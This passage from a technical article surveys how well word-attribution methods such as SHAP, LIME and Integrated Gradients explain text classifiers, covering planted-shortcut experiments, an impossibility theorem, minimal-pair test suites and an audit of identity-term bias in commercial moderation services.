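| Gradient times input | 1.00 / 0.76 / 0.92 | 0.29 / 0.58 / 0.31 |
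| Gradient, L2 norm | 0.95 / 0.50 / 0.51 | 0.99 / 0.99 / 1.00 |
| Integrated Gradients, all-zero baseline | 1.00 / 0.72 / 0.83 | 0.29 / 0.58 / 0.31 |
| Integrated Gradients, unknown-word or mask baseline | 1.00 / 0.87 / 0.71 | 0.71 / 0.58 / 0.71 |
| LIME, 3,000 samples | 1.00 / 0.84 / 0.85 | 0.98 / 0.88 / 0.77 |

Gradient times input always found the single token in the LSTM and usually missed it in BERT. The L2 norm generally did better in BERT, where it scored 0.99 or more on seven of the nine tests across all three datasets and never below 0.87. In the LSTM, it did well on single tokens in film reviews but stayed near 0.5 on all six tests with two-token shortcuts, which is the score for finding one token of the pair and missing the other. On the Wikipedia comments with ordered pairs, a reader would have had to read an average of 13 tokens down the ranked list to see both.

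Minor settings mattered as much as the choice of method. The L2 norm of the gradient was the best option for BERT, although some researchers had considered it unsuitable because it can't be negative. Taking the mean of the same gradient instead lowered precision to between 0.34 and 0.46. Integrated Gradients depended heavily on the baseline. With a single planted token in long reviews, its precision in BERT was 0.99 with a mask-symbol baseline, 0.59 with the all-zero baseline that Sundararajan and colleagues recommend for text, and 0.28 with the symbol that pads short texts to a fixed length. Increasing the number of steps from 100 to 1,000 made little difference, so a user can't make up for a bad baseline with more computation. More samples did help LIME. On ordered pairs in long reviews, increasing the number from 100 to 1,000 raised its precision in BERT from 0.44 to 0.70, though going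 to 3,000 added only 0.01.

Another research team used the mean gradient and a similar form of Integrated Gradients to search the same short reviews for single-token shortcuts, and found them only 12 to 13% of the time. Bastings and colleagues attribute this low rate to how the methods were configured.

Each figure comes from a single training run, so differences of a few hundredths mean little, but the gap between 0.29 and 0.99 is too large to dismiss for that reason. The planted shortcuts were also unusually easy to find, which is a more serious limitation. The tokens #0 and #1 predicted the label perfectly and never appeared with another meaning, except as decoys that the researchers scattered through some texts. The name of a social group, which a hate-speech classifier might misuse, predicts the label only some of the time, and the model combines it with other evidence. Finding #0 therefore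 doesn't show that a method can find a shortcut based on a group name, though a method that misses #0 will probably miss that shortcut too.

Zhou and colleagues instead ensure that the model relies on the planted feature by scrambling the original labels. With two classes, if they keep each label with probability *r* and flip it otherwise, a model that ignores the planted feature has an expected accuracy of at most max(*r*, 1 − *r*), or 50% when *r* is 0.5. Any model that reliably does better must be using the planted feature. They tested this on bird photographs with artefacts such as watermarks and blurring. In models with over 95% accuracy, none of five attribution methods consistently placed nearly all of its score on the altered area. SHAP did best, placing an average of 69% of its score there when the area covered 40% of the image.

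They also noticed that a model can use the absence of a planted feature. If a watermark appears only on images of one of two species, a missing watermark is good evidence for the other. Similarly, a moderation classifier might let a message through because the message lacks a word that most violations contain, and no score on the words that are there would reveal this.

### Scores when there is nothing to find

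Planted shortcuts test whether an attribution method finds a strong signal. Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025), in *Explanation Bias is a Product*, tested methods on data with no signal. They generated sequences of 20 tokens, such as random strings of full stops and commas, and labelled them at random. They then trained BERT and its successor ModernBERT on these sequences, ten times each with different random starting points, and recorded which token each of six attribution methods ranked first. The models performed at chance level. Since there was nothing to learn, the methods should have ranked each position first about equally often.

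The attribution scores were not spread evenly. Kamp and colleagues measured how far they departed from an even spread on a scale from 0 (perfectly even) to 1. Across positions in BERT, the plain gradient scored between 0.39 and 0.53 on the three artificial datasets, and the other methods between 0.11 and 0.37. In ModernBERT, the plain gradient reached 0.66 on the full stops and commas, with a strong bias towards the start of the sequence. Integrated Gradients was more even across positions there but was biased towards full stops over commas. ModernBERT, the newer model, had weaker position biases than BERT on two of the datasets but stronger biases towards particular tokens on all three.

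These preferences might come from the models rather than the methods. A model that has learned nothing useful still computes an output, and if that output depends mostly on the first token, a faithful method should score that token highest. Kamp and colleagues respond that the methods gave different results for the same models, so at least some of the methods must have introduced preferences. That seems right, but it doesn't show how much of the plain gradient's preference came from the method.

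Comprehensiveness and sufficiency did not help distinguish the methods. On the dataset where Kamp and colleagues reported these scores, the averages for all the methods lay between −0.07 and 0.01, and the plain gradient looked no worse than the rest. The scores were close to zero because removing tokens from a text barely changes the output of a model that has learned nothing.

Both models were almost always right on a real task, recognising texts that state causes. LIME mostly highlighted causal verbs such as "produce" and "weaken" when applied to BERT, while Integrated Gradients applied to ModernBERT highlighted a mix of such verbs, punctuation and topic words. In texts without a causal statement, the methods highlighted more punctuation and function words.

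A similar problem could affect the 2,000 violations a day that the invented service's classifier misses. An engineer who wants to know why the classifier missed one would run attribution on a message in which it detected little sign of a violation. The top-scoring word may then reflect the attribution method's tendencies more than the classifier's decision.

### An audit of seven decision models

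Delaunay's audit applies these ideas to small decision models. It tested attribution on six of the seven models, using 100 texts that included 40 invented emergency department notes. Each note mixed clinical signs with filler, and some also contained an alarming detail with no diagnostic value.

One note described a 31-year-old man with sudden facial droop and slurred speech, and mentioned that he wore reading glasses and that a relative had insisted on the ambulance. A 4-billion-parameter model gave a probability of 0.987 that he needed immediate care. Deleting any one word changed the probability by less than 0.01 because the other signs of a stroke remained. Leave-one-out's top five words were "minutes", "droop", "glasses", "arrived" and "insistence". LIME's top three were "droop", "slurred" and "sudden", as were KernelSHAP's when it used log-odds. Ordinary KernelSHAP ranked "ambulance"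 second.

Delaunay also measured how many of the top-ranked words fell inside the sentences with clinical signs, counting only notes that the model had classified correctly. On a model with 0.8 billion parameters, the share was 48 to 56%, depending on the method and the form of the question, compared with about 33% for a random ranking. On the larger models it was 51 to 58%. Close to half of the top words were therefore outside those sentences. This test can't show whether the model used those words or the methods picked them wrongly, because the clinical signs are what a doctor would look for and not necessarily what the model used. Leave-one-out had the highest share on the small model, although it did worse than the other methods when Delaunay deleted words step by step.

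Delaunay also measured how well the linear formula behind LIME and KernelSHAP scores reproduced the model's outputs for hundreds of partial versions of a text. The measure was R², which is 1 for a perfect fit and 0 for a fit no better than always predicting the average. On yes-or-no questions about sentence pairs, the median R² was 0.028 for probabilities and 0.333 for log-odds. These figures aren't directly comparable because they describe different quantities, but neither is good. A ranking can still be useful when the fit is this poor, but adding up the scores of several words is not a reliable way to predict what would happen without them.

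The clearest results come from planted rules. Delaunay put these into the question that accompanies each text, not into the training data. For example, the question instructed the model to classify a note as immediate if it contained the code word "saffron", whatever the symptoms. This avoids retraining, but the model may disobey, so the first step was to see whether it complied. The smallest model almost never did. All the models with at least 3 billion parameters did so in 85 to 96% of cases. Delaunay then ran the attribution methods on cases where the model had followed the rule, and measured the share of top-ranked words that were code words:

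| Rule | Leave-one-out | LIME | KernelSHAP | KernelSHAP on log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One code word | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Either of two code words | 0.64 | 0.74 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Any of three code words | 0.66 | 0.49 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Both of two code words | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| One code word, plus a lookalike | 0.76 | 0.92 | 0.87 | 0.93 |

When any one of three words was enough to satisfy the rule, LIME scored 0.49, not far above the 0.33 of a random ranking. Bastings and colleagues' results did not show this problem because none of their three shortcuts was an either-or rule. The samples are small, with 27 different texts behind the two either-or rows, but the two versions of KernelSHAP differed from the other methods by a statistically significant amount.

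KernelSHAP found the code words about equally well under "either" and "both", but its scores don't reveal which rule the model was following. Four runs of the model are enough to find out for a given pair:

interaction = v(both) − v(only A) − v(only B) + v(neither)

For the slang names A and B, this is 0.95 − 0.90 − 0.90 + 0.10 = −0.75. A negative result means that the words can substitute for each other, and a positive result means that they work only together. On the planted rules, the sign was correct in 98 to 100% of cases once the true pair was known.

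### When methods disagree, and when they agree

Disagreement between attribution methods is hard to resolve on a real classifier with no planted rules. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Dhara and Sheth (2026) trained a model to detect toxic comments on news sites and explained its decisions with both SHAP and Integrated Gradients. The model classified 94% of comments correctly but caught only 62% of the toxic ones. SHAP concentrated its scores on a few explicit words, such as insults, which suggests that the model reacts to vocabulary. Integrated Gradients spread its scores across the text, which suggests that the model weighs context. In one harmless comment, Integrated Gradients gave its three highest scores to "away", "war" and "to".

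Dhara and Sheth see a trade-off between clarity and coverage of context, but one method's attributions may instead be wrong. Their evidence consists of selected examples, and we can't tell which method was closer to the truth without knowing what the model actually relied on. The choice of method could determine whether the invented service appears to satisfy a rule against keyword-matching.

Agreement among attribution methods doesn't show that their scores are right, although a method that disagrees with the rest may deserve suspicion. In all six of Kamp and colleagues' combinations of model and artificial dataset, the method that differed most from the others also had the strongest position preference. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (Xie and Al-Moubayed, 2026) compared SHAP, Integrated Gradients and gradient times input on features inside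 a small language model. These features were patterns of internal activity rather than words, so the researchers could switch one off or turn it up and measure the effect. The methods' rankings correlated with each other at 0.42 to 0.80, but their correlations with the measured effects were mostly too weak to distinguish from chance. In the main comparison, the exceptions were between 0.25 and 0.28.

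Such agreement is unsurprising, since all three methods analyse the same function and two of them use the same gradients. Xie and Al-Moubayed also edited sentences to create cases with a known answer. The methods identified the changed features fairly well when the edit added a clause expressing an opinion (0.79, where 0.5 is chance), but not when it deleted the only word expressing one (0.52). The deletion result fits Zhou and colleagues' warning about absent features.

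### Small changes to the text

An explanation can also change when the text barely does. In *Robust Explanations for User Trust in Enterprise NLP Systems*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) edited reviews and news items slightly, for example by adding typos, removing words, reordering text, or translating it into German and back. Across 64,800 cases, they used leave-one-out to find the most important word before and after each edit. That word changed in 47% of cases for BERT and its close relative RoBERTa, and in 12.5% for four generative language models with 7 to 70 billion parameters.

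The gap remained when Zhang and colleagues counted only cases in which the classifier gave the same answer both times. BERT's top word still changed in 47% of these cases, compared with 7.5% for the largest model. In a smaller comparison on BERT, the top word changed in 74% of cases with LIME and 59% with leave-one-out.

Some changes are unavoidable, because an edit that deletes words sometimes deletes the top one. Replacing words with synonyms changed the top word in only 2 to 3% of cases for either group. The generative models differed from BERT in design and were also at least fifty times larger, so the study can't show whether design or size made the difference. High stability may also sometimes be an artefact of how ties are broken. If a very confident model's probability doesn't change when any single word is removed, all the words tie, and Zhang and colleagues' procedure picks the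 leftmost. That word would often stay on top after an edit without being informative.

Stability and faithfulness are different properties. A method that always highlighted the first word would be almost perfectly stable but useless. But instability is a practical problem for a service that shows users the "reason" for a decision, because two people who post nearly the same message could receive different reasons for the same outcome.

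### What a passed test allows

Suppose the invented service plants a made-up word in a copy of its training data, retrains its classifier, and finds that the gradient's L2 norm ranks that word first 99% of the time. The service then has good reason to use the L2 norm on classifiers of that design to look for single words that decide the outcome. The result doesn't extend to the plain mean of the gradient, to a classifier with a different architecture, or to rules that either of two words can trigger. Each of those changes turned a good result into a bad one in at least one of the experiments above.

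The test also covers only models that nobody designed to defeat it. A model can be built to look harmless to perturbation methods.

If the service then runs the L2 norm on its real classifier and finds no suspicious word, it can be fairly confident that no single word dominates the decisions it examined as strongly as the planted one did. It learns much less about weaker shortcuts, patterns such as sentence structure that no single highlight can show, and messages it did not examine. If a group's name repeatedly gets the highest score, the service can test directly whether the classifier relies on that name.

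A service that rents its classifier usually can't retrain it or see its gradients. If the model accepts written instructions, the service can plant rules in them, as Delaunay did, and use them to test attribution methods that need only the model's outputs. Otherwise it has to rely on tests that someone else ran on a similar model, and those results can transfer badly, as they did between BERT and the LSTM.

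## Different models with the same attribution scores, and direct tests of behaviour

An attribution method can pass a planted-word test, and its scores can be exactly right by its own definition, without settling how the classifier would treat a slightly different message. In the earlier example, either of two slang names for a drug, A or B, was enough to get a message flagged. Compare that classifier with one that needs both words:

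| Words present | Either-word model | Both-words model |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Only A, or only B | 0.90 | 0.15 |
| Both | 0.95 | 0.95 |

In the both-words model, adding A raises the probability by 0.05 if B is absent and by 0.80 if B is already present. These figures are reversed in the either-word model. The average is 0.425 in both models, so A and B each have a Shapley value of 0.425 in both. Integrated Gradients also gives each word 0.425 in both models. Any complete method that treats A and B alike must do the same, because the two scores must add up to 0.85.

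The models behave differently, though. Deleting one of the words lowers the probability by 0.05 in the either-word model and by 0.80 in the both-words model. With a threshold of 0.5, the either-word model would still flag the shortened message, but the both-words model would not. A user who learns that A and B "contributed 0.425 each" can't tell whether removing one of them would get the post published, and the head of moderation can't tell whether the classifier catches messages that use only one of the names.

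### The impossibility theorem

Bilodeau and colleagues proved that a similar ambiguity affects every complete and linear attribution method, including SHAP and Integrated Gradients. They treat reading an attribution as a statistical test, in which someone uses only the attribution scores to decide which of two claims about a model's behaviour near a particular input is true.

Suppose the invented service's classifier also receives the share of capital letters in each message. The head of moderation wants to know whether that share matters for a message that is 80% capitals. Either the output stays the same as the share moves between 70% and 90%, or it changes by some amount large enough to care about. Two numbers describe how well a rule for reading the scores answers this:

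- Specificity is the probability that the rule answers "no effect" when the share has no effect.
- Sensitivity is the probability that it answers "effect" when the share has one.

Both are worst-case figures, meaning that each takes the lowest probability over all the models that fit the description. A person who ignores the scores and answers "effect" 30% of the time has a sensitivity of 0.3 and a specificity of 0.7. Random guessing always gives a sum of 1 in this way. The theorem is that no rule based on the scores of a complete and linear method can do better:

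specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1

The result needs two assumptions. First, the feature must vary continuously around its current value, and the baseline must include some values outside the range in question. Second, the class of possible models must be rich enough to include some that behave in any chosen way inside that range and follow straight lines outside it. Moderately sized neural networks meet the second assumption if they are built from ReLU units, a standard component that turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged.

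The proof constructs two models that a reader of the scores can't tell apart. With a baseline message that is 10% capitals, it goes like this:

1. Take a model that adds up separate functions, one for each feature. Because the attribution method is linear, the score for capitals depends only on the function for capitals.
2. Because the method is complete, that score is the function's value at the message minus its value at the baseline.
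3. Let the function be flat at 0.6 between 70% and 90% capitals. Outside that range, draw the line so that it reaches 0.2 at 10% capitals. The score is 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4, although the share has no effect in the range that matters.
4. Build a second function that climbs from 0.5 to 0.7 between 70% and 90%, passing through 0.6 at 80%. Draw its line so that it also reaches 0.2 at 10% capitals. The score is again 0.4.

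If a rule returns "effect" with probability *q* for a score of 0.4, its sensitivity is at most *q* because it returns "effect" for the climbing function with that probability. Its specificity is at most 1 − *q* because it does the same for the flat function. The sum of the two therefore can't exceed 1. This limit doesn't depend on the score being 0.4. If both lines had reached 0.6 at the baseline, both scores would have been 0, and one of the two models would still be sensitive to capitals.

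So a positive score doesn't guarantee that raising a feature raises the output, and a score of zero doesn't guarantee that the output doesn't depend on that feature. People do draw such conclusions. For example, Bilodeau and colleagues quote a study of clinical trials in which researchers took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on patients' measured risk.

### How far the theorem reaches

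Bilodeau and colleagues offer some evidence that the problem extends beyond the pairs of models used in the proof, which training might rarely produce. They consider curves of the form *ax*ⁿ − *x*, with *a* drawn from a normal distribution. For suitable baselines, the sign of a complete and linear score does not match the direction of the curve at least a quarter of the time.

They also ran experiments on networks trained on five tabular and three image datasets. To find the true answer, they moved one feature up and down by as much as 10% of its range and recorded the output. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Plain gradients, LIME and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over slightly altered inputs, sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but no method did well on images. None of the datasets was text, so these results are only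 indirect evidence about a moderation classifier.

The theorem also assumes continuous inputs, which is a more serious problem for text. Bilodeau and colleagues say it would also hold for discrete inputs that take more than a few values, but a word in a deletion test is only ever present or absent. The proof relies on changing the output at the baseline without changing the behaviour in question. This is impossible for a single word, because the output without the word is the behaviour in question. The theorem can apply to Integrated Gradients, which works with continuous embeddings, but it then concerns shifts in the numbers that represent a word, and most of those shifts don't correspond to any edit a user could make.

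Words A and B show that Shapley values can mislead about deletion anyway, through interactions instead of baselines. With two words, A's Shapley value is

φ(A) = ½ × [effect of adding A on its own + effect of deleting A from the full text]

The score determines only the sum of the two effects. On the log-odds scale, which has no upper or lower limit, any score is compatible with any deletion effect.

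A word that affects the prediction can even get a score of zero. For example, "lovely" might lower the probability of a violation from 0.40 to 0.20 in an otherwise neutral message, but raise it from 0.60 to 0.80 next to an insult, where it sounds sarcastic. In the message with the insult, its Shapley value is ½ × (−0.20 + 0.20) = 0, yet deleting it lowers the probability by 0.20. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026) collects cases in which a relevant feature gets a SHAP score of 0. In *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*, Huang and Marques-Silva (2023) show that for some classifiers, Shapley values rank features that are provably irrelevant to a prediction above relevant ones.

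The theorem doesn't cover every model and method. If the model is linear, most attribution methods describe it correctly. The gradient is always right about sufficiently small changes, since it doesn't depend on a baseline. Other methods fall outside the theorem because they lack one or both of the properties it requires. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) drops completeness as too restrictive and keeps linearity. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) describes a method that has neither property, because it only compares scores with each other, and adding the same constant to all of them changes nothing. But a method isn't shown to work just because the theorem doesn't apply to it.

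Two other papers study features that tend to occur together, as slang names for the same drug might. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) describes Bilodeau and colleagues' result as one about complicated models, whereas its own theorems show that scores for single features fail even on very simple functions with one group of correlated features. It proposes scoring groups instead. For A and B, though, the group score would be 0.85 in both models. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) shows that equally good models can rank such features in opposite orders. A service that retrains its classifier could therefore see A ranked first one month and B the next, with no change in accuracy.

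### What defenders of attribution reply

*The Attribution Impossibility* says that SHAP correctly computes the Shapley values of whatever model it is given, so its result is not a criticism of SHAP. Sarpong and Commey similarly argue that scores have meaning only relative to the assumptions behind them, and that many well-known failures come from leaving those assumptions unstated. They separate attribution from the causal question of how a prediction would change if someone changed a feature. This is a fair defence of the mathematics, but it doesn't help a user who wants to know what to delete to change a prediction, because that is the causal question.

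*Should we stop interpreting ML models because XAI methods are imperfect?*, an essay whose author also wrote a book on SHAP, offers a more practical defence. It argues that a scenario in which a method misleads people is no more reason to abandon the method than an electric shock is to abandon toasters. The test is whether the method does more good than harm, which nobody has measured across a representative sample of uses. The essay points out that SHAP reproduces the coefficients of a linear model and the curves of an additive one, and reports that, in the author's experience, different methods have usually given a coherent picture. It also concedes that interpretation becomes "a bit tricky" when features interact, as they often do in a neural text classifier.

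Others have tried to repair SHAP. *Towards trustable SHAP scores* (2024) proposes a new definition that avoids all the known cases of unsatisfactory scores, though it may not avoid cases that haven't been found yet. *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values* (Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg, 2025) proves a stronger result about the narrower question of when a feature can be safely dropped. Practitioners often average the size of a feature's SHAP values over many examples and drop the feature if the average is small. The paper first shows that this can go wrong, because a feature can have a SHAP value of exactly 0 on every real example even though the model clearly depends on it. This happens because SHAP also runs the model on unrealistic combinations of features, and the model's behaviour there can cancel out its behaviour on real data.

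Their remedy is to shuffle each column of the data separately before computing the scores, so that the averages also cover the unrealistic combinations. A small average then justifies dropping the feature, and the guarantee holds for KernelSHAP even when it approximates the true Shapley values badly. SHAP values can therefore support some conclusions, but this one is about whether a model needs a feature at all, and it does little to explain why the model flagged one message. For a classifier that reads text, shuffling would also produce many jumbles of words that nobody would write.

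### Asking the model directly

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then running the model enough times to find out. To see whether a feature matters within a range of width δ, draw *n* random values from the range, run the model on each, and answer "effect" if the output ever moves. A model that ignores the feature never triggers a false alarm, so specificity is 1. To bound the chance of missing a real effect, assume that the output can't change faster than some rate *L*. An effect of size ε then can't be a spike of zero width. It has to show up over a stretch of about 2ε/*L*, and each random value has a chance of landing there:

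sensitivity = 1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

With an effect of 0.01, a range of 0.05 and *L* = 1, each run has a 40% chance of finding the effect, and five runs have a 92% chance. The number of runs needed rises steeply when several features can act together. For ten features, the chance per run is 0.4¹⁰, about one in 9,500, so a sensitivity of 90% takes about 22,000 runs, which Bilodeau and colleagues round to 20,000.

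Questions about words take less computation to answer. One extra run shows whether deleting A changes the decision on a message, and leave-one-out repeats this for every word. But the result covers only that message. The head of moderation wants to know whether the classifier generally treats a group's name as a sign of hate speech. Answering that takes many texts, chosen so that differences in the output have only one plausible cause.

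### Minimal pairs and test suites

A minimal pair is two texts that differ in one respect. Sometimes the difference should change the classifier's decision. *Evaluating ChatGPT's Performance for Multilingual and Emoji-based Hate Speech Detection* (2023) uses the example of "I hate women", which a classifier should flag, and "I hate pizza", which it shouldn't. For other pairs, such as "Being gay is great" and "Being straight is great", the decision should stay the same. Filling the gap in a template such as "Being ___ is great" with different words produces many pairs.

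A functional test suite organises such texts by the ability they test. In *HateCheck*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020) defined 29 abilities that a hate-speech classifier should have, based on earlier research and interviews. They wrote test cases for each and had annotators check them. All the cases for one ability share a correct label, so the suite gives a separate accuracy figure for each ability. Röttger and colleagues wanted this detail because accuracy on held-out data, the usual measure, can hide specific weaknesses, and held-out data often have the same gaps and biases as the training set.

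*Multilingual HateCheck* (2022) extends the approach to ten languages, with 27 tests in most of them. Some tests cover different kinds of hate, such as slurs or threats. Others use similar vocabulary in texts that are clearly not hateful, including counter-speech, where someone quotes or mentions a hateful statement to object to it. A classifier that only matches keywords would do well on the slurs but fail on the counter-speech.

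Test suites start from a list of known problems. Attribution can add to the list. Suppose the invented service computes word scores for a hundred wrongly flagged messages, and "gay" keeps coming out on top. The service could proceed as follows:

1. State a hypothesis that could turn out false: the classifier flags some innocent messages because they contain "gay", and would not flag them if they contained "straight" instead.
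2. Draw 400 innocent messages that contain "gay" from the service's traffic, whether or not the classifier flagged them. Using only the wrongly flagged ones would exaggerate the effect.
3. Replace the word in each message, and discard pairs in which the swap changes more than the group. "Straight" has other meanings, for example.
4. Run the classifier on both versions at the threshold in use, and count the pairs in which the decision changes.

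Suppose all 400 pairs pass the check and the decision changes in 40 of them. The flip rate is then 10%, with a 95% confidence interval of 7.4% to 13.3%. Suppose also that the classifier flagged only the "gay" version in 36 of those 40 pairs and only the "straight" version in the other 4. If both directions were equally likely, a split at least that uneven would occur about once in five million trials, so chance is a poor explanation.

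That interval treats the 400 pairs as independent. If the service had made them from 20 templates with 20 names each, it would in effect have tested only 20 sentences, and the true uncertainty could be much larger. The flip rate also doesn't increase when the classifier flags both versions of a message, so a classifier that flagged everything would have a flip rate of zero.

### An audit of five moderation services

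Hartmann and colleagues used labelled test sets, word swaps and attribution together in their 2025 audit of commercial moderation services. Between March and August 2024 they sent about five million queries to Perspective API and to services from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. The texts came from four datasets. Civil Comments and HateXplain contain mostly explicit hate speech. SBIC and ToxiGen focus on implicit hate, which belittles a group without slurs or threats. Part of ToxiGen is machine-written.

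The error rates differ greatly, both between services and between kinds of text:

| Service | Civil Comments: harmless texts flagged / hateful texts missed | SBIC: harmless texts flagged / hateful texts missed |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon Comprehend | 7.5% / 8.1% | 12.9% / 25.1% |
| Google Natural Language | 58.4% / 1.8% | 50.3% / 22.4% |
| Microsoft Content Moderator | 20.4% / 28.1% | 32% / 42% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 17.1% / 25.6% | 9% / 53.4% |
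| Perspective API | 3.3% / 20.9% | 21.8% / 55% |

Every service missed more of the hate in SBIC than in Civil Comments. On ToxiGen, Perspective API missed 75% of hateful texts while flagging only 1.2% of harmless ones. Its threshold partly explains the misses. Perspective API would score a randomly chosen hateful text from ToxiGen above a randomly chosen harmless one 83% of the time, so a lower threshold would have caught more hate but also flagged more harmless texts. Google's service, by contrast, flagged too many harmless texts. Of 400 ToxiGen texts about Jewish people, half of them hateful, it flagged 385, which must include at least 185 of the 200 harmless ones.

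#### Swapping identity terms

Error rates alone can't show that identity terms cause the errors, because texts about different groups also differ in other ways. Hartmann and colleagues therefore took 34 terms for marginalised groups and swapped each for a counterpart, such as "muslim" for "christian" or "gay" for "straight". This gave them 25,738 pairs from templates and 9,190 from HateXplain. They measured the change in the service's score, which differs from a flip rate because a score can change without crossing the threshold.

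Terms for LGBTQIA+ people raised the hate score more than the counterpart terms did, in every service and every sample. The average gap was 0.24 for "gay" and 0.05 for the broader label "LGBTQ+". Amazon's service gave noticeably higher scores to terms for Muslims and Jews in harmless texts, but the gap disappeared in hateful ones. Terms for Latin American people mostly received lower scores than "white" did. OpenAI's service had the smallest gaps overall.

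Google's service had wrongly flagged many texts about Muslims, which suggested that it was reacting to the word "muslim", but swapping the terms barely changed its scores. Hartmann and colleagues suspect that other words in those texts caused the errors, and leave the discrepancy for further research.

Both sets of pairs have weaknesses. The 13,626 template pairs for LGBTQIA+ terms come from only 1,514 sentences, each used with nine terms. Some of the HateXplain pairs are not equivalent. In one pair, the original sentence claims that Jews run the government, and the altered version replaces Jews with Christians. Only the original repeats an old antisemitic conspiracy theory, so a good classifier should score the two differently. Score gaps on the harmless template sentences are therefore better evidence of bias.

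#### What attribution added

Hartmann and colleagues then used more than a million queries to run SHAP on the texts that each service had misclassified in ToxiGen and HateXplain. Identity terms were prominent in the false alarms. For OpenAI's service on ToxiGen, the top five words in the false alarms were "gay", "kill", "chinese", "muslim" and "christians". In the hateful texts that services had missed, the top words included pleasant ones such as "lucky", "brave" and "health".

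Two of the researchers also read about 2,000 of the errors and sorted them by cause. Implicit hate made up 19 to 28% of the missed texts, depending on the service. Among the false alarms, 6 to 27% were neutral mentions of a group and 6 to 9% were counter-speech. These are shares of the errors, so they don't measure how often a service wrongly flags counter-speech. If a service received little counter-speech, it could wrongly flag all of it and counter-speech could still be a small share of its false alarms.

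The attribution results are weaker evidence than the swaps. Because Hartmann and colleagues ran SHAP only on errors, they can't compare the role of identity terms in wrong decisions with their role in right ones. Their sorting of errors into categories isn't independent confirmation either, because they used the SHAP highlights to choose the category. For example, they classed an error as stereotyping if SHAP highlighted only the group's name in a neutral sentence. The finding that the services rely on identity terms therefore rests mainly on the swaps, and the researchers had chosen those terms before running SHAP. Attribution did find words outside the list of 34, such as "israeli", "chinese" and "mohammed", and each could be used to build another set of pairs.

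#### Which of the services still run

The figures describe services as they were in mid-2024, and some of these are being discontinued. Perspective API shuts down on December 31, 2026. Microsoft deprecated Content Moderator in February 2024, just before the audit began, and will retire it on March 15, 2027. According to Microsoft's *Azure AI Content Safety Frequently Asked Questions*, the replacement grades texts by severity instead of giving a yes-or-no answer for each type of content, and it covers several languages, while the old classifiers handled only English. The replacement is different enough that the audit's error rates don't apply to it.

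OpenAI's newer moderation model has a September 2024 date in its name, a month after the audit ended. For Amazon, Hartmann and colleagues could record only an interface version from 2017, because the company didn't disclose which model was behind it. An outsider can't check whether a later model is the one they tested. Their numbers may therefore not apply to a current service, but a customer could run the same swaps on it in a few hours.

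### What the pairs leave out

A set of pairs tests only the hypothesis its writer had in mind. *Multilingual HateCheck* leaves out reclaimed slurs, which members of a group use about themselves, because most of its languages have no direct equivalent. A classifier could pass every test in it and still mishandle reclaimed slurs in a language that has them. Hartmann and colleagues tested only English, and found that services often missed hate when the author used an unfamiliar expression for the target group. By the time testers list such an expression, its users may have switched to another. Attribution can suggest some of the missing hypotheses, but only for words that it ranks highly and someone finds suspicious.

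A flip rate also doesn't show how often a failure happens in use. In the invented service's test, the classifier flagged 9% of innocent messages when they contained "gay" but not when they contained "straight". If 200 innocent messages a day contain "gay", this failure accounts for about 18 of the 4,000 that the classifier wrongly flags each day. If 20,000 do, it accounts for 1,800, nearly half. The test would give the same result in both cases, and the service can only find out which applies by sampling the messages it receives.

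## What people conclude about a model from highlighted words

The head of moderation at the invented service opens 50 messages that the classifier has handled, each with its most influential words in colour. The coloured words are insults, threats and names of drugs. Most people would conclude that the classifier is sound, but that conclusion depends on several inferences:

1. The highlighted words look like good reasons, so the classifier decided these messages for good reasons.
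2. It decided these messages for good reasons, so it decides messages in general for good reasons.
3. It decides for good reasons, so it will be right about messages it has not yet received.

Planted-word tests show that highlights are not always faithful to the model. But each of these inferences can fail even when they are.

### Reading reasons into words

A highlight shows that a word mattered, and the reader has to work out why. *Why is “Problems” Predictive of Positive Sentiment?* (Qu, Arguello and Wang, 2024) describes an experiment in which researchers highlighted random words in reviews as if those words had predicted the sentiment. The participants made up reasons why the words were predictive. A reader can therefore form a convincing explanation of a model from highlights that contain no information about it.

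Qu and colleagues studied the opposite mistake, distrusting a word that the model uses correctly. They trained simple classifiers on Amazon reviews from five product categories, and all of them did well on new reviews. In reviews of car products, the word "fit" predicted a negative review, because buyers expect parts to fit and rarely mention it when they do, so the word mostly appears in complaints. Without that explanation, the prediction looks like a fault, since it's good when a part fits. Similarly, "problems" predicted a positive review, because people write "no more problems".

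Qu and colleagues tested how well people judge such words by giving each of 300 participants four words whose role was hard to guess. The participants said which sentiment each word predicted and whether an AI system should treat it as strong evidence. The right answer to the second question was always yes, because leaving out any of these words made the classifier significantly worse. Participants with no further information chose the right sentiment 50% of the time and answered both questions correctly 25% of the time, the rates expected from guessing.

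Participants who could see how many positive and negative training reviews contained the word, together with example reviews or common phrases, did significantly better. Those who saw only the counts also made better judgements, but they were not significantly better at describing situations in which people would use the word that way, so they had accepted the model's association without understanding it.

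Most influential words are less puzzling than these, so 50% is not a typical success rate. But the study shows that people can't tell an odd but useful word from a shortcut just by looking at it. Even "fit" is not a good reason in every review, because these classifiers gave each word a single weight. "Fit" therefore counts against a product even when the review calls it "a perfect fit", and the other words have to outweigh it.

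A classifier that relies on sensible words can still misclassify new texts. In Qu and colleagues' data, "minutes" predicted positive reviews of car products, which people could install in minutes, and negative reviews of pet products, which broke within minutes. A classifier that had learned the first association would make mistakes on pet products. The same can happen within one kind of text. The word "kill" is relevant to moderation, but in Hartmann and colleagues' audit, it was one of the top words in the false alarms of OpenAI's service.

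### From fifty messages to a million

Suppose the invented service's classifier also relies on a shortcut, and the shortcut occurs in a share *s* of messages. If someone reads the explanations of *n* messages chosen at random, the chance of never seeing the shortcut is

P(never seen) = (1 − s)ⁿ

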